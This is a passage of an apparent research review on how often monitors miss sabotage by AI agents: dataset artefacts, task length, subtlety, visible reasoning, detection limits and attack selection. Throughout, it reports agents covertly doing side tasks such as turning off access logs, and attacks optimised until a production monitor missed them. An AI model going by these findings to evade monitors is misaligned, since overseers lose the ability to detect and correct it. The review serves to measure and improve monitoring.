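A monitor can also catch sabotage by spotting traces of how the dataset was made. Many of METR's prompted agents wrote in their reasoning that the user had told them to sabotage the task, which no agent acting on its own would write. METR had a language model edit these passages so that the sabotage sounded like the agent's own idea. METR put the reasoning from all runs through the same process, so that signs of editing wouldn't reveal which ones were prompted. A check of a hundred runs found no incorrect edits, which still allows an error rate of up to about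 3%.

The edits removed the mention of instructions, but many agents still state that they want to sabotage the task. METR acknowledges that the prompted examples are often obvious. A low miss rate on these runs is weak evidence that a monitor would catch an agent that did not state its intentions.

Other clues are much harder to spot. *The Oversight Gap* tests whether monitors notice when an assistant gives one customer another customer's data. For each of 40 kinds of data, its first version had one value that belonged to the customer and one that belonged to someone else. Both values were supposed to be equally plausible, so that a monitor reading a single transcript could only guess. Two frontier language models checked all 40 pairs and found no problems.

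A sign test then showed that the benchmark was biased. In 28 of the pairs, one value was clearly larger, later or of a higher tier, and in 25 of those 28 that value belonged to the other customer. If the order were random, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 30,000 times. A monitor could therefore beat chance by treating large values as suspicious. The bias only became visible when someone counted across pairs, because each pair may have looked fine on its own.

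The repaired version draws both values at random from a pool, then randomly picks which one belongs to the customer. Three of the original findings no longer held. For example, monitors that could see the customer's true stored value had appeared to be 90% accurate, but their accuracy fell to 68% once the size of the values no longer helped them.

Whole datasets can have a recognizable style. *RH-Detect* trained a small language model to detect reward hacking using examples from six sources. The model reached an AUROC of 0.997 on new examples from those sources. When one source at a time was left out of training, the average AUROC on the missing source was only 0.895, compared with 0.859 for the same model without this training. Much of what the model learned was probably specific to the sources, such as their templates and formatting.

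StepShield's results also depend heavily on the part of the dataset used. On 216 runs from new templates, the main language-model monitor missed about 5% of attacks, with a false alarm rate of 5.6%. On 1,278 runs from the older templates, it missed about 38%, with a false alarm rate of 36.4%. Discriminability, d′, falls from about 3.3 to 0.7, so a different threshold can't explain the gap. Felicia and colleagues attribute the false alarms to unusually difficult harmless runs in the older set, but that doesn't explain the extra misses. A regression that pools the two sets needs at least a term for which set each run came from.

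Before running any monitor, researchers can check whether features such as length distinguish attacks from their harmless twins. In matched pairs, they can count how often the attack is longer and apply a sign test. They can also fit a regression that predicts which texts are attacks using only length, formatting and the model that wrote the text. If the regression's AUROC on new tasks is well above 0.5, a monitor could do well without detecting the harm. Some differences may result from the harm itself, which can take extra steps, but researchers will at least know about them.

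### The fields a dataset needs

Most datasets contain only the attacks that passed some kind of selection. Yang and colleagues skipped a question if five attempts didn't produce both a correct answer and a misled one. *AgentHazard* (2026), a benchmark of harmful behavior in agents that operate computers, has fewer cases for some combinations of harm and attack type because those attacks were unreliable or too explicit. Such choices can bias a model that predicts misses, and nobody can estimate the bias without a record of what was dropped. Two of the sources in *RH-Detect* come closer to providing such a record because they label failed or ambiguous attempts separately. *RH-Detect* keeps these attempts in its data but excludes them from the comparison of attacks and harmless runs.

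The table below shows a full record for the invented payroll attack. The last two fields need a new row each time a monitor reads the transcript. Each discarded attempt should also have a record, with the reason for dropping the attempt, even if its transcript is no longer available.

| Field | Invented entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Main task, task family and side task | Fix a date error; payroll software; turn off the access log | Estimating task effects and resampling by task |
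| Harmless twin | Run 212: same repair, log left on | Separating suspicion of the task from suspicion of the harm |
| Agent | Name and exact version | Separating the agent from the kind of attack |
| Attack method | Told to do the side task and hide it; no feedback from a monitor | Comparing attacks produced in different ways |
| Attempts | Five: two refusals, one failure, one dropped as too obvious, one kept | Estimating the effect of selection |
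| Outcome and evidence | Harm occurred; the log was off at the end of the run | Counting only attacks that took place |
| Label check | Two reviewers, both certain | Repeating the analysis without doubtful cases |
| Length | 25 minutes for a person; 18,000 tokens; 40 steps | Comparing definitions of length |
| Position of the harm | Step 31 only | Modeling when the monitor raises the alarm |
| Subtlety | 3, 2 and 3, from three raters who didn't know the verdict | Estimating the effect of subtlety and the rating error |
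| Disguise | Actions: false comment; reasoning: omits the change | Separating disguised actions from disguised reasoning |
| Monitor set-up | Model, version and instructions; read the whole transcript, including the reasoning | Comparing monitors and what they could see |
| Verdict | Score 35, threshold 60, not flagged; threshold set on 1,000 harmless runs | Modeling scores as well as misses |

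## What has been found about length, subtlety and missing evidence

Published studies of monitors rarely have records this complete. Most compare results between groups of attacks, one feature at a time, instead of fitting a regression to several features at once. Their results still show which features belong in a regression, and suggest that length needs several columns and that some features need a separate coefficient for each monitor.

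### The time a person would need

METR's January 2026 study is the most direct test of whether monitors miss more when tasks are longer. Each agent worked on one of 6 main tasks while trying to complete one of 9 side tasks unnoticed. The monitors didn't see the side task's instructions, and METR set their thresholds for a 5% false alarm rate.

The main tasks ranged from looking up a number on Wikipedia (about 2 minutes for a person) to a machine-learning exercise (an estimated 8 hours). The side tasks ranged from counting the odd numbers in a short list (9 seconds) to solving a mathematical puzzle (2 hours). METR found no convincing relationship between the length of either task and how often agents completed the side task without being caught.

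A fairly strong effect of task length on miss rate could easily go undetected in these six main tasks and nine side tasks. With six tasks, a correlation between task time and miss rate has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, and with nine, about 0.67. Three of the main tasks are versions of the same exercise. Eight of the side tasks take three minutes or less, so any trend among the side tasks would depend almost entirely on the ninth, a puzzle. METR also timed people on only two of the 15 tasks and estimated the other times.

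METR mainly reports the share of all runs in which the agent completed the side task and the monitor did not flag it. This share depends on the agent's skill as well as the monitor's, so longer side tasks can look easier to monitor just because agents complete fewer of them. Suppose a monitor misses 20% of successful attacks, whatever the side task. If an agent completes 90% of short side tasks and 50% of long ones, 18% of the short attempts and 10% of the long ones will succeed without being flagged.

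METR did find that detection varied with the models' ability. It measures ability by time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. Monitors with longer time horizons caught more runs, and agents with longer time horizons went uncaught more often. Among agents whose reasoning the monitor could not see, the share of uncaught runs rose with the ratio of the agent's time horizon to the monitor's. For agents with visible reasoning, METR had less data and the pattern was less clear.

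Some of this trend must also come from stronger agents completing more side tasks. METR separately shows results for successful side tasks only, which is the better basis for a model of misses. On a logarithmic scale, the ratio becomes a difference:

log(agent's horizon / monitor's horizon) = log(agent's horizon) − log(monitor's horizon)

A regression on the ratio of the agent's time horizon to the monitor's assumes that doubling the agent's horizon has the same effect as halving the monitor's. Including the logarithms of the two horizons as separate features would test this assumption.

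### The number of steps in the run

Felicia and colleagues sorted attacks by the number of steps in the run. For a monitor based on a language model, the share of detected attacks first flagged at the start of the harm or within the next three steps fell steadily with length:

| Steps in the run | Language-model monitor | Guard that matches fixed patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 3–8 | 71% | 34% |
| 9–14 | 59% | 26% |
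| 15–20 | 47% | 18% |

These figures leave out the attacks the monitor missed, so they don't show that it missed more in long runs. Part of the decline also occurs because a window of four steps covers half of an eight-step run but only a fifth of a twenty-step run. Given how Felicia and colleagues chose run lengths and the start of the harm, a monitor that flagged every run at a random step would score about 56% on the short runs and 22% on the long ones. The language-model monitor beat those scores by about 15 points on short runs and 25 points on long ones. Its alarms came later in long runs, but it was no worse at locating the harm.

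The monitor was also less prompt when the harm began late. It scored 68% when the harm started in the first quarter of the run and 49% when it started in the last quarter. A late start gives the monitor more harmless steps on which to raise a false alarm, and a first flag raised before the harm doesn't count as prompt.

How much history the monitor read made little difference to how many attacks it caught. Felicia and colleagues report that it caught 58% when it read only the current step, 62% when it also read the five preceding steps, and 60% when it read all of them. With 639 attacks, differences of two points could be due to chance. These runs had at most 20 steps, so even the full history was short.

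*The Oversight Gap* tested whether monitors detected leaked customer data in transcripts of 2 to 64 turns. The monitors received two runs of the same request and a rule for comparing them. Two of the seven monitors lost up to 39 percentage points of accuracy between the shortest and longest transcripts, and ended barely better than chance. The other five stayed level or improved by up to 9 points.

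Average accuracy declined smoothly with transcript length, but no individual monitor's accuracy did, so a single coefficient for length would be misleading. The decline in two of the monitors couldn't be predicted from their results on short transcripts, so each monitor needs to be tested separately on long ones. The accuracy measure weights catching leaks and passing harmless runs equally, so the result doesn't show whether misses or false alarms increased.

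In most data, runs with more steps also contain more text, and a regression may be unable to separate the two. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, separated them by design in a study of whether agents succeed at long tasks. Each task came in three versions:

- one instruction per turn, with the full history
- the same number of turns, with a shortened history
- all the instructions in a single turn

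The task stayed the same, so any difference in success came from how it was presented. A researcher could test monitors in a similar way by editing saved transcripts. One version would keep every step but shorten the tool results, and another would keep all the text but merge it into fewer steps. The edits would need to leave the harmful act and its context unchanged. Mittal's shortened history removed some of the agent's earlier work, so the agent lost information as well as text.

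### The length of the agent's reasoning

An agent's reasoning text can have the opposite effect from other text. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI ran agents at several levels of reasoning effort and found that monitors generally did better when the agents wrote longer reasoning. Under their measure, monitors also score higher for passing harmless runs, so flagging more runs can't by itself explain the improvement.

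Longer reasoning may be easier to monitor because it contains more evidence. Comparing effort settings doesn't isolate the effect of length, though, because a higher setting can also change what the agent does. Guan and colleagues also followed two models through training, and the monitor's performance mostly rose and fell with the length of the models' reasoning.

One of their experiments shows that reasoning length is only a proxy for information. To check whether their tests would detect a loss of visible evidence, they trained an agent to produce uninformative reasoning. At first its reasoning became much shorter and the monitor's performance dropped. Then the length levelled off, but performance kept falling. A regression that measures only the length of the reasoning would miss that second decline, so it also needs a rating of whether the reasoning mentions the harmful act.

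Longer reasoning also makes transcripts longer. Most transcripts that were too long for METR's monitors came from agents with visible reasoning. A researcher should therefore count reasoning tokens separately from other tokens. Suppose each doubling of tool output multiplies the odds of a miss by 1.3, and each doubling of reasoning multiplies them by 0.7. Doubling both multiplies the odds by 0.91, so a researcher who ran a regression on total tokens could conclude that length hardly matters.

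### Subtlety

METR read some of the transcripts that its strongest monitors had missed and found that the side task tended to take just one subtle action. In many of the attacks that the GPT-5 monitor missed, the agent had worked out an answer in its hidden reasoning and only had to write down a number or a few words. The same monitor caught nearly every successful attack when the side task was longer or more obvious, including the two-hour puzzle.

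This suggests that the lengths of the main task and the side task could have opposite effects on detection. A long side task usually leaves a larger trace, while a long main task surrounds the trace with more text. METR noticed that GPT-4o and similar monitors missed side tasks more often when the main task was long. But METR's reviewers knew which attacks the monitors had missed, so their impressions of subtlety weren't independent of the results.

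Researchers at Aether, an AI safety research group, report that splitting a monitor's work into two stages helped it catch subtle attacks but not others. One language model read the whole transcript and picked out suspicious quotations. Another saw only the task and the quotations, and gave the score. In tests on saved solutions to short programming tasks, at a 1% false alarm rate, the two-stage monitor caught 18.2 percentage points more of the subtle attacks than the next-best monitor, 0.3 points fewer of the other attacks, and 12.0 points more overall.

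The improvement is real, but it is weak evidence about subtlety because "subtle" was defined circularly. A side task counted as subtle if a monitor that saw only the agent's actions caught it less than half of the time. Existing monitors already caught most of the other attacks, which left little room for improvement. The result shows that the two-stage monitor helped most where existing monitors did badly, but not that it helps with small or ordinary-looking traces.

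In *Monitoring Untrusted Cyber-Offense Agents*, Chally and Jenish (2026) used two harmless side tasks as stand-ins for attacks and fixed their subtlety in advance, at 0.30 and 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. The results are inconclusive. A monitor that saw only the agent's actions had an AUROC of 0.51 for the conspicuous task and 0.55 for the subtle one, both close to chance. The agent carried out the subtle task only 37 times out of 75, compared with all 75 for the conspicuous one.

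Including attacks that never happened pulls the AUROC towards 0.5. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.75 on the attacks that took place and 0.5 on the rest would have an overall AUROC of about 0.62. But here, restricting the analysis to the 37 completed attacks raised the AUROC only to 0.56. The main problem was that the monitor could hardly detect either side task. Even with a better monitor, two side tasks would not be enough to separate the effect of subtlety from that of their other differences.

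### The kind of misbehavior

Yang and colleagues report miss rates for three categories of misbehavior. The table shows the miss rate, then the false alarm rate, for four of their monitors that gave a plain yes or no. The discriminability, d′, in brackets is calculated from those two rates.

| Monitor | Safety and permission violations | Flattery and bias | Gaming the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
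| GPT-4o-mini | 49%, 29% (0.6) | 29%, 25% (1.2) | 18%, 50% (0.9) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1%, 47% (2.4) | 33%, 21% (1.2) | 10%, 65% (0.9) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6%, 40% (1.8) | 24%, 18% (1.6) | 21%, 55% (0.7) |
| Qwen3-14B | 14%, 52% (1.0) | 49%, 14% (1.1) | 38%, 47% (0.4) |

Specification gaming is the hardest category for three of the four monitors by d′, which takes both misses and false alarms into account. These three monitors caught many cases of it only because they flagged so many examples in that category, including about half or more of the harmless ones. They missed flattery and bias most often, but they rarely flagged harmless examples in that category.

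GPT-4o-mini missed about half of the safety and permission violations, which the other three monitors rarely missed, and its d′ is also lowest for these violations. Each category has more than 400 examples of misbehavior, so the standard errors of the miss rates are only about two percentage points, and chance can't explain the difference. A regression on these data would need a separate set of category coefficients for each monitor.

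The categories also differ in subject matter. The examples of flattery and bias come largely from mathematics, science and moral questions, while the safety violations come from general questions and programming. These sets of examples differ in difficulty, but the results don't establish that the kind of misbehavior is the reason.

### Visible reasoning

METR measured how much access to GPT-5's written reasoning helped monitors catch its side tasks. On average, the monitors caught 52% of successful side tasks without the reasoning and 80% with it, so the miss rate fell from 48% to 20%, an odds ratio of about 0.27.

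METR first published these catch rates as 39% and 92%, then changed them to 30% and 88%, and corrected them again in July 2026. The summary at the top of the study still gives the old gain of over 50 percentage points, although the corrected gain is 28. Both earlier, incorrect pairs give an odds ratio of about 0.06, a much stronger effect than the corrected figures support.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the corrected catch rates are 72% when monitors can't see the agent's reasoning and 78% when they can. METR had only summaries of this reasoning, but had GPT-5's in full. The monitors also caught Claude Sonnet 4.5 often without seeing its reasoning, which left less room for improvement. METR could use only some of its main tasks with visible reasoning, so the two sets of runs may also differ in other ways.

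In the wider set of tests by Guan and colleagues, monitors that read only the reasoning did much better than monitors that read only actions and final answers, and monitors generally did best when they could read everything.

Other researchers have reported that monitors often do better with less information. Chally and Jenish tested this by giving eight monitors the same 225 runs with and without the agent's reasoning. Including the reasoning lowered one monitor's AUROC by 0.19 and raised another's by 0.18. The 95% interval for the effect excluded zero for three of the eight monitors, and those three effects were not all in the same direction. A study that used only one of these monitors could have concluded that reasoning helps or that it harms, depending on the monitor.

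An agent's reasoning can mislead a monitor as well as inform it. Chally and Jenish found that in 11 of the 225 runs, the agent claimed to have read a file that didn't exist. Aether suspected that a monitor may also do poorly because it reads about the side task in the agent's reasoning and wrongly concludes that the user asked for it.

Visible reasoning probably reduces misses in most set-ups, especially when the reasoning is complete and the monitor is strong. METR's and OpenAI's results both support this. The eight monitors in the conflicting test were small open models that struggled to detect the attacks at all, so their results may not apply to stronger monitors. Those results are still a good reason to estimate the effect separately for each monitor.

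### When the evidence is absent

Sometimes the transcript simply doesn't contain enough information to tell an attack from a harmless run. *The Oversight Gap* measures this with a limit on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the catch rate and the share of harmless runs passed:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (catch rate + 1 − false alarm rate)

= ½ + ½ × (catch rate − false alarm rate)

The limit depends on how much transcripts of attacks differ from those of harmless runs. Let P1 be the distribution of transcripts from attacks, and P0 the distribution from harmless runs. A monitor in effect chooses a set F of transcripts to flag. Its catch rate is P1(F), the share of attack transcripts it flags, and its false alarm rate is P0(F), the share of harmless transcripts it flags.

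The total variation distance, TV, is the largest possible value of P1(F) − P0(F) over every set F that a monitor could choose. It is 0 if attacks and harmless runs produce exactly the same transcripts equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same transcript. No monitor's catch rate can exceed its false alarm rate by more than TV, so:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV

A monitor that sometimes flags at random can't exceed this limit, because its accuracy is an average of the accuracies of monitors that stay within it.

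In an invented version of the payroll example, the transcripts differ only in whether the agent changed the settings of the access log:

| What the transcript shows | Share of harmless runs | Share of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the log | 70% | 20% |
| A change with a stated reason | 25% | 40% |
| A change with no stated reason | 5% | 40% |

The best strategy is to flag every transcript that shows a change to the log. This catches 80% of attacks and falsely flags 30% of harmless runs, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0.5 and balanced accuracy can't exceed 75%. A more capable monitor would do no better, because nothing else in the transcripts distinguishes attacks from harmless runs.

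The same reasoning gives a lower limit on the miss rate at a fixed false alarm rate:

miss rate ≥ 1 − false alarm rate − TV

With a 2% false alarm rate, 48% is a lower bound on the share of attacks that the monitor in the example misses, but the true minimum is 84%. The monitor does best by flagging two fifths of the unexplained changes, which brings its false alarm rate to 2% and catches only 16% of attacks.

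If an attack leaves no trace, a monitor can flag it only as often as it flags harmless runs. Suppose 10% of attacks are like this. At a 2% false alarm rate, the monitor will miss 98% of them, which adds 9.8 percentage points to the overall miss rate. To reduce these misses, the developer would have to collect more evidence, for instance by recording the agent's reasoning or checking the state of the system after the run, because a better monitor with the same evidence would still miss them.

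### When monitors overlook the evidence

TV is unknown for most real transcripts, so *The Oversight Gap* used artificial ones in which it could be set exactly. In the hardest version, the customer's own value and the leaked one come at random from the same pool, so leaks and correct answers look identical and TV is 0. In easier versions, a chosen share of the leaks contains a value of the wrong type, such as a blood group instead of an address. A monitor can catch all of those leaks without false alarms, so TV equals that share.

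When TV was 0, nine language-model monitors necessarily performed at chance. When TV was 1, every leak contained a value of the wrong type, and a 20-line program scored 100%. The nine monitors averaged only 60.9%, and the best reached 70%, even though they had all the evidence they needed.

When *The Oversight Gap* told seven of the monitors to check whether the value was of the right kind, their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. The same instruction didn't help when TV was 0, which confirms that it hadn't given the monitors a hidden clue to the answers. The remaining 16-point gap to 100% is unexplained. The monitors' general ability showed no clear relationship with their results, but nine monitors are too few to rule out a moderate one.

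A monitor can also lack the background knowledge to recognise the evidence. *The Oversight Gap* divides a monitor's shortfall from 100% into three parts:

1 − balanced accuracy = ½(1 − TV) + ½(TV − TV_H) + (½ + ½TV_H − balanced accuracy)

TV_H is the largest difference between catch rate and false alarm rate that any monitor with the available background knowledge could achieve. The three parts measure the balanced accuracy lost because evidence is absent, because the monitor doesn't know how to recognise it, and because the monitor could have used it but didn't. If TV is 0.5, TV_H is 0.4 and the balanced accuracy is 60%, these losses are 25, 5 and 10 percentage points.

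A further experiment tested whether monitors needed more evidence or better instructions by varying both. It again used leaks that a monitor can't recognise from a single run. The figures are average balanced accuracies.

| What the monitor received | No comparison rule | Comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| Two runs of the same request, with different data from other customers | 65.8% | 90.0% |
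| One run and the customer's true value | 68.2% | 100% |

When the monitor had only one run, the rule required it to imagine a second and compare the two. This was useless because the imagined value matched the real one only 1.2% of the time. The monitors needed both the rule and the extra evidence, since the evidence alone helped only a little.

Transcript length made no difference when the evidence was absent. Monitors given a single run stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% as transcripts grew from 2 to 64 turns. Including many attacks with missing evidence in a regression would weaken the estimated effect of length, because these attacks are equally hard to detect at any length. The researcher should either mark them in a separate column or leave them out when estimating the effects of other features.

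In ordinary transcripts, a researcher can still find a lower limit for TV. Rearranging the bound gives:

TV ≥ 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

If reviewers who know what kind of harm to look for reach a balanced accuracy of 85% on a mixed set of attacks and harmless runs, the total variation distance (TV) between the attack and harmless transcripts must be at least 0.7. If a monitor scores 60% on the same transcripts, at least 25 points of its shortfall come from failing to use evidence that was present. The reviewers need the same instructions for every transcript, since a hint that appears only with attacks would reveal which ones they are. Poor results from the reviewers would not prove that the evidence is absent, because they could have overlooked it too.

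A monitor can also detect the harmful act but classify it as innocent, which METR found relatively common. Aether saw monitors quote incriminating passages and then give a very low suspicion score, so it passed the quotations to another model. The monitor in the invented payroll example made this mistake when it explained the log change as tidying up.

The two-stage monitor still did poorly on two side tasks. Aether read ten transcripts from those tasks and found that in eight, the agent had explicitly mentioned the side task. The first model often didn't quote these passages, so the second never received them. Most of these misses came from overlooked evidence, though ten transcripts are too few for a reliable percentage.

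Researchers can often separate these causes without new tests, because many monitors write an assessment before giving a score. For each miss, a reviewer can record whether the transcript contains evidence of the harm and, if so, whether the assessment mentions it. A regression can then estimate how much each feature affects noticing the harm and judging it correctly. Length might mostly affect noticing, while a plausible false explanation might mostly affect judgement.

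### Direction and strength of the evidence

None of these studies reports a regression of a monitor's misses on several attack features. METR correlated the share of uncaught runs with the ratio of time horizons. Mittal fitted slopes on the logit scale, but for agents' success at their tasks. The limit on balanced accuracy was proved mathematically, and the other results in the table come from comparing groups or conditions. Such a comparison can show cause and effect where the study varied only one feature, as in the tests with one run or two, but not where it compared existing categories of attack.

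| Feature | Effect on misses | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Time a person would need | No convincing trend | Very weak: METR had only 15 tasks, most of the side tasks very short |
| Agent's time horizon relative to the monitor's | More uncaught runs | Moderate, but stronger agents also complete more side tasks |
| Steps in the run | Later alarms; effect on misses unknown | Weak: Felicia and colleagues measured only the attacks that monitors detected |
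| Turns in the transcript | Large loss of accuracy for some monitors, none for others | Moderate: *The Oversight Gap* varied length directly, but in artificial transcripts |
| Length of the agent's reasoning | Fewer | Moderate: Guan and colleagues used many tests, but effort settings change more than length |
| Subtlety | Probably more | Weak: METR's reviewers knew the verdicts, Aether's label is circular, and Chally and Jenish had a monitor near chance |
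| Kind of misbehavior | Varies by monitor | Strong that the sets of examples in Yang and colleagues differ; weak that the kind of misbehavior is the cause |
| Visible reasoning | Usually fewer | Moderate: large gains for strong monitors, mixed results for small ones |
| No evidence in the transcript | As many as with random flagging | Proved; how often it happens in real attacks is unknown |

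## Confounding by how the attacks were chosen

Most of the comparisons behind these findings are between attacks that people made in different ways, for different tasks, and then filtered. To fix a monitor, a developer has to know which of those differences led to the misses.

### From association to cause

Suppose a study finds that a monitor misses long attacks more often than short ones. The conclusion that length causes misses depends on five premises:

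1. The difference isn't due to chance.
2. The monitor's verdict didn't affect the length of the run.
3. "Length" is one thing, which could change while the rest of the attack stayed the same.
4. The long and short attacks were alike in everything else that affects misses.
5. Nobody chose the attacks in a way that depended on both their length and the verdict.

Chance can produce a difference even in a large study. If all the long attacks come from three side tasks, the study is effectively comparing those three tasks with the rest, however many runs it includes.

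If the monitor can stop a run it flags, its verdict can affect the attack's length. Caught attacks then end early and missed attacks run to the end, so missed attacks would tend to be longer even if length had no effect on detection. Using a measure of length that is fixed before the monitor can intervene, such as the time a person would need for the task, avoids this.

Nor is length one thing, since the answer may depend on whether a researcher adds tool output or reasoning.

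The last two premises are the hardest to defend. Long attacks may come from more skilled or more persistent attackers, which would confound the effect of length. The rule for choosing attacks may also have created an association.

### Effort that looks like length

In this invented example, a researcher tests a monitor on 400 attacks. Half took little effort to produce and are mostly short, while the other half took a lot of effort and are mostly long. Each entry gives how many attacks the monitor missed.

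| | Short attacks | Long attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 9 of 180 (5%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| High effort | 5 of 20 (25%) | 45 of 180 (25%) |
| All | 14 of 200 (7%) | 46 of 200 (23%) |

Length makes no difference at either level of effort, but a regression on length alone gives an odds ratio of about 4, with a 95% interval from 2.1 to 7.5. Collecting more attacks in the same proportions would only narrow the interval around 4. Adding effort to the regression lowers the odds ratio for length to 1 and gives an odds ratio of 6.3 for effort.

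If the next batch consisted of long attacks that took little effort, the regression on length alone would predict a miss rate of 23%, but the true rate would be 5%.

### One monitor, four attack methods

Real attack methods can differ by much more than this. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) give the full results behind the 0.2% to 23% range that AISI published in November 2026. They tested a monitor that OpenAI had previously used in production, running on GPT-5.4. They varied only the attack method and the degree of optimisation, and kept the same monitor and 30 combinations of main task and side task. The table gives miss rates for completed side tasks, with 95% intervals.

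| Attack method | Before optimisation | At the level the monitor missed most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% (0.0–1.2%) | Not optimised |
| 2 | 0.5% (0.0–1.9%) | 6.4% (2.6–11.1%) |
| 3 | 0.5% (0.0–1.9%) | 20.8% (12.5–29.6%) |
| 4 | 0.3% (0.0–1.7%) | 23.0% (10.8–36.8%) |

The intervals are wide, partly because Griffin and colleagues resampled the tasks as well as the runs. Methods 3 and 4 can't be distinguished at their highest levels. But the gap between the lowest and highest miss rates is far too large to be chance. Even the closest ends of their intervals, 1.2% and 10.8%, differ by a factor of ten in odds.

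The degree of optimisation mattered about as much as the method. Under method 3, the miss rate rose from 0.5% to 5.1%, 11.6%, 20.4% and 20.8% as optimisation increased. The researchers had limited success for several weeks before they found attacks that the monitor often missed, so a team that stopped early could have reported a miss rate of 0.5% or less. The miss rate could also be higher than 23.0%, because none of the optimisation used the monitor under test.

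The attack method also changed which side tasks the monitor missed. The next table covers five of the six side tasks, with methods 2 to 4 at their final level of optimisation. Where the monitor missed nothing, the table gives the number of attacks instead of an interval.

| Side task | Method 1 | Method 2 | Method 3 | Method 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 23 | 0 of 42 | 0 of 30 | 74.1% (50.0–95.8%) |
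| B | 1.1% (0.0–5.6%) | 9.4% (0.0–23.4%) | 33.3% (12.6–54.8%) | 1.6% (0.0–7.9%) |
| C | 0 of 30 | 8.3% (0.7–19.1%) | 22.2% (6.7–37.8%) | 0 of 21 |
| D | 0 of 30 | 8.5% (0.0–20.5%) | 16.7% (4.4–31.1%) | 45.0% (20.0–68.4%) |
| E | 0 of 30 | 5.9% (0.0–14.8%) | 33.3% (11.1–56.7%) | 0 of 20 |

Griffin and colleagues give an interval of 0.0% to 0.0% wherever there were no misses, because resampling data without misses can never produce a miss. The true miss rates could be higher, since the upper limit for no misses in 20 attacks is about 14%, even if the attacks are independent. The fall from 33.3% to 0.0% on task E is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

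Task A was the easiest for the monitor under method 3 and the hardest under method 4, and the reverse was true of task E. Any feature that A has and E lacks would seem to prevent misses under method 3 and cause them under method 4. In a regression on both sets of attacks, that feature's coefficient would mostly reflect how many attacks came from each method.

Miss rates also differed between software environments, in opposite directions for two monitors. The GPT-5.4 monitor missed 6.4% of method 2's attacks in the main environment and 0.2% (0.0–1.1%) in a second one. A monitor with the same instructions but a smaller model, Qwen 3.8 27B, missed 11.1% (6.6–16.3%) in the main environment and 36.8% (28.8–45.7%) in the second.

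### The instructions behind the attacks

A label such as "method 2" can cover many different instructions to the people or AI systems that produce the attacks. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, studied how much such instructions matter. Red-teaming means testing an AI system by trying to provoke harmful behavior from it. They reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods and found that the instructions differed along thirteen dimensions, including length and how precisely they named the harm.

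They then took five real sets of instructions as templates and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 instructions. One language model produced 100 attacks from each, and Feffer and colleagues tried them all on five target models. After they removed failed responses, 20,812 remained. They fitted a logistic regression with random intercepts:

logit P(attack succeeds) = level of detail + examples given + harm defined + length of instruction + (kind of harm) + (template) + (target model)

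The terms in brackets are the random intercepts. All four properties of the instructions had statistically significant effects:

| Property | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Length: short, medium, long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| Detail about the harm: low, medium, high | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Examples: given, not given | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| Definition of the harm: given, not given | 15.1%, 18.7% |

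In the raw figures, long instructions did slightly better than short ones. Once the regression accounted for the other properties and the random intercepts, short instructions did clearly better. The raw comparison was confounded because it mixed the effect of length with the effects of whatever else the long instructions had in common.

The averages by level of detail are misleading too. More detail steadily lowered the success rate for two of the three kinds of harm. For psychological harm, the rate fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%, and this increase accounts for the whole rise in the average at the highest level of detail.

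Feffer and colleagues assigned the kind of harm and the level of detail, so each template appears with every combination of the two. They didn't assign length, examples or definitions, and they warn that differences between the templates may explain part of those effects. Whether an instruction had examples or a definition depended entirely on its template, so for those two properties the study has in effect five observations, one per template, not 20,812. The p-value of 0.042 for definitions is therefore weak evidence. Each instruction also produced about 500 responses, but the regression has no random intercept for the individual instruction, so it probably overstates the certainty about length too.

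The outcome was whether a target model gave a harmful answer, as judged by another language model, so the percentages can't be applied to monitors. But if the wording of instructions changes which attacks succeed against a chatbot, it could also change which attacks a monitor misses, and few datasets of attacks record that wording.

### Choosing attacks by their outcome

Researchers often choose attacks for study partly by whether a monitor missed them. In one common case, logistic regression works very well despite this selection.

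Suppose a monitor has missed 200 of 10,000 attacks. Rating the subtlety of all 10,000 would take too long, so the researcher keeps all 200 misses and a random 400 of the 9,800 catches. Epidemiologists call this a case-control design. If k is the chance of keeping an attack, then for attacks with any given features:

odds of a miss in the sample = true odds × k(missed) / k(caught)

Here the factor is 1 / (400/9,800) = 24.5 for every attack, whatever its length or subtlety. Multiplying all the odds by the same number adds a constant on the logit scale, so only the intercept changes. *Ignoring Non-ignorable Missingness* (Rabe-Hesketh and Skrondal, 2022) gives the full derivation. *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies* (Prentice and Pyke, 1979) showed that ordinary logistic regression also gives valid standard errors for the odds ratios.

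The predicted miss rates will be much too high until the researcher corrects the intercept. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, give the formula:

corrected b0 = b0 − ln[ (1 − τ)/τ × y/(1 − y) ]

Here τ is the true share of misses and y is their share in the sample. With τ = 2% and y = 1/3, the researcher subtracts ln(24.5), or about 3.2. King and Zeng advise that collecting more than about two to five times as many common outcomes as rare ones seldom helps much.

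The design works only if the researcher selects the missed attacks and the caught attacks the same way. King and Zeng warn against comparing liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of the population, because the patients also differ from the sample in how readily they seek medical care. A researcher would make the same mistake by taking the missed attacks from a red team's list of its most impressive attacks and the caught attacks from routine tests.

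Bartlett, Harel and Carpenter (2015), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Exposure Odds Ratios in Complete Records Logistic Regression*, work out which other kinds of selection are harmless. Their results are about medical records with missing data, but they apply to any reason for leaving a case out. For a regression of misses on length and attack method, they are:

| What the chance of keeping an attack depends on | Intercept | Slope for length | Slope for attack method |
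|---|---|---|---|
| Length, attack method or both | Unbiased | Unbiased | Unbiased |
| Verdict | Biased | Unbiased | Unbiased |
| Verdict and attack method | Biased | Unbiased | Biased |
| Verdict, length and attack method | Biased | Usually biased | Usually biased |
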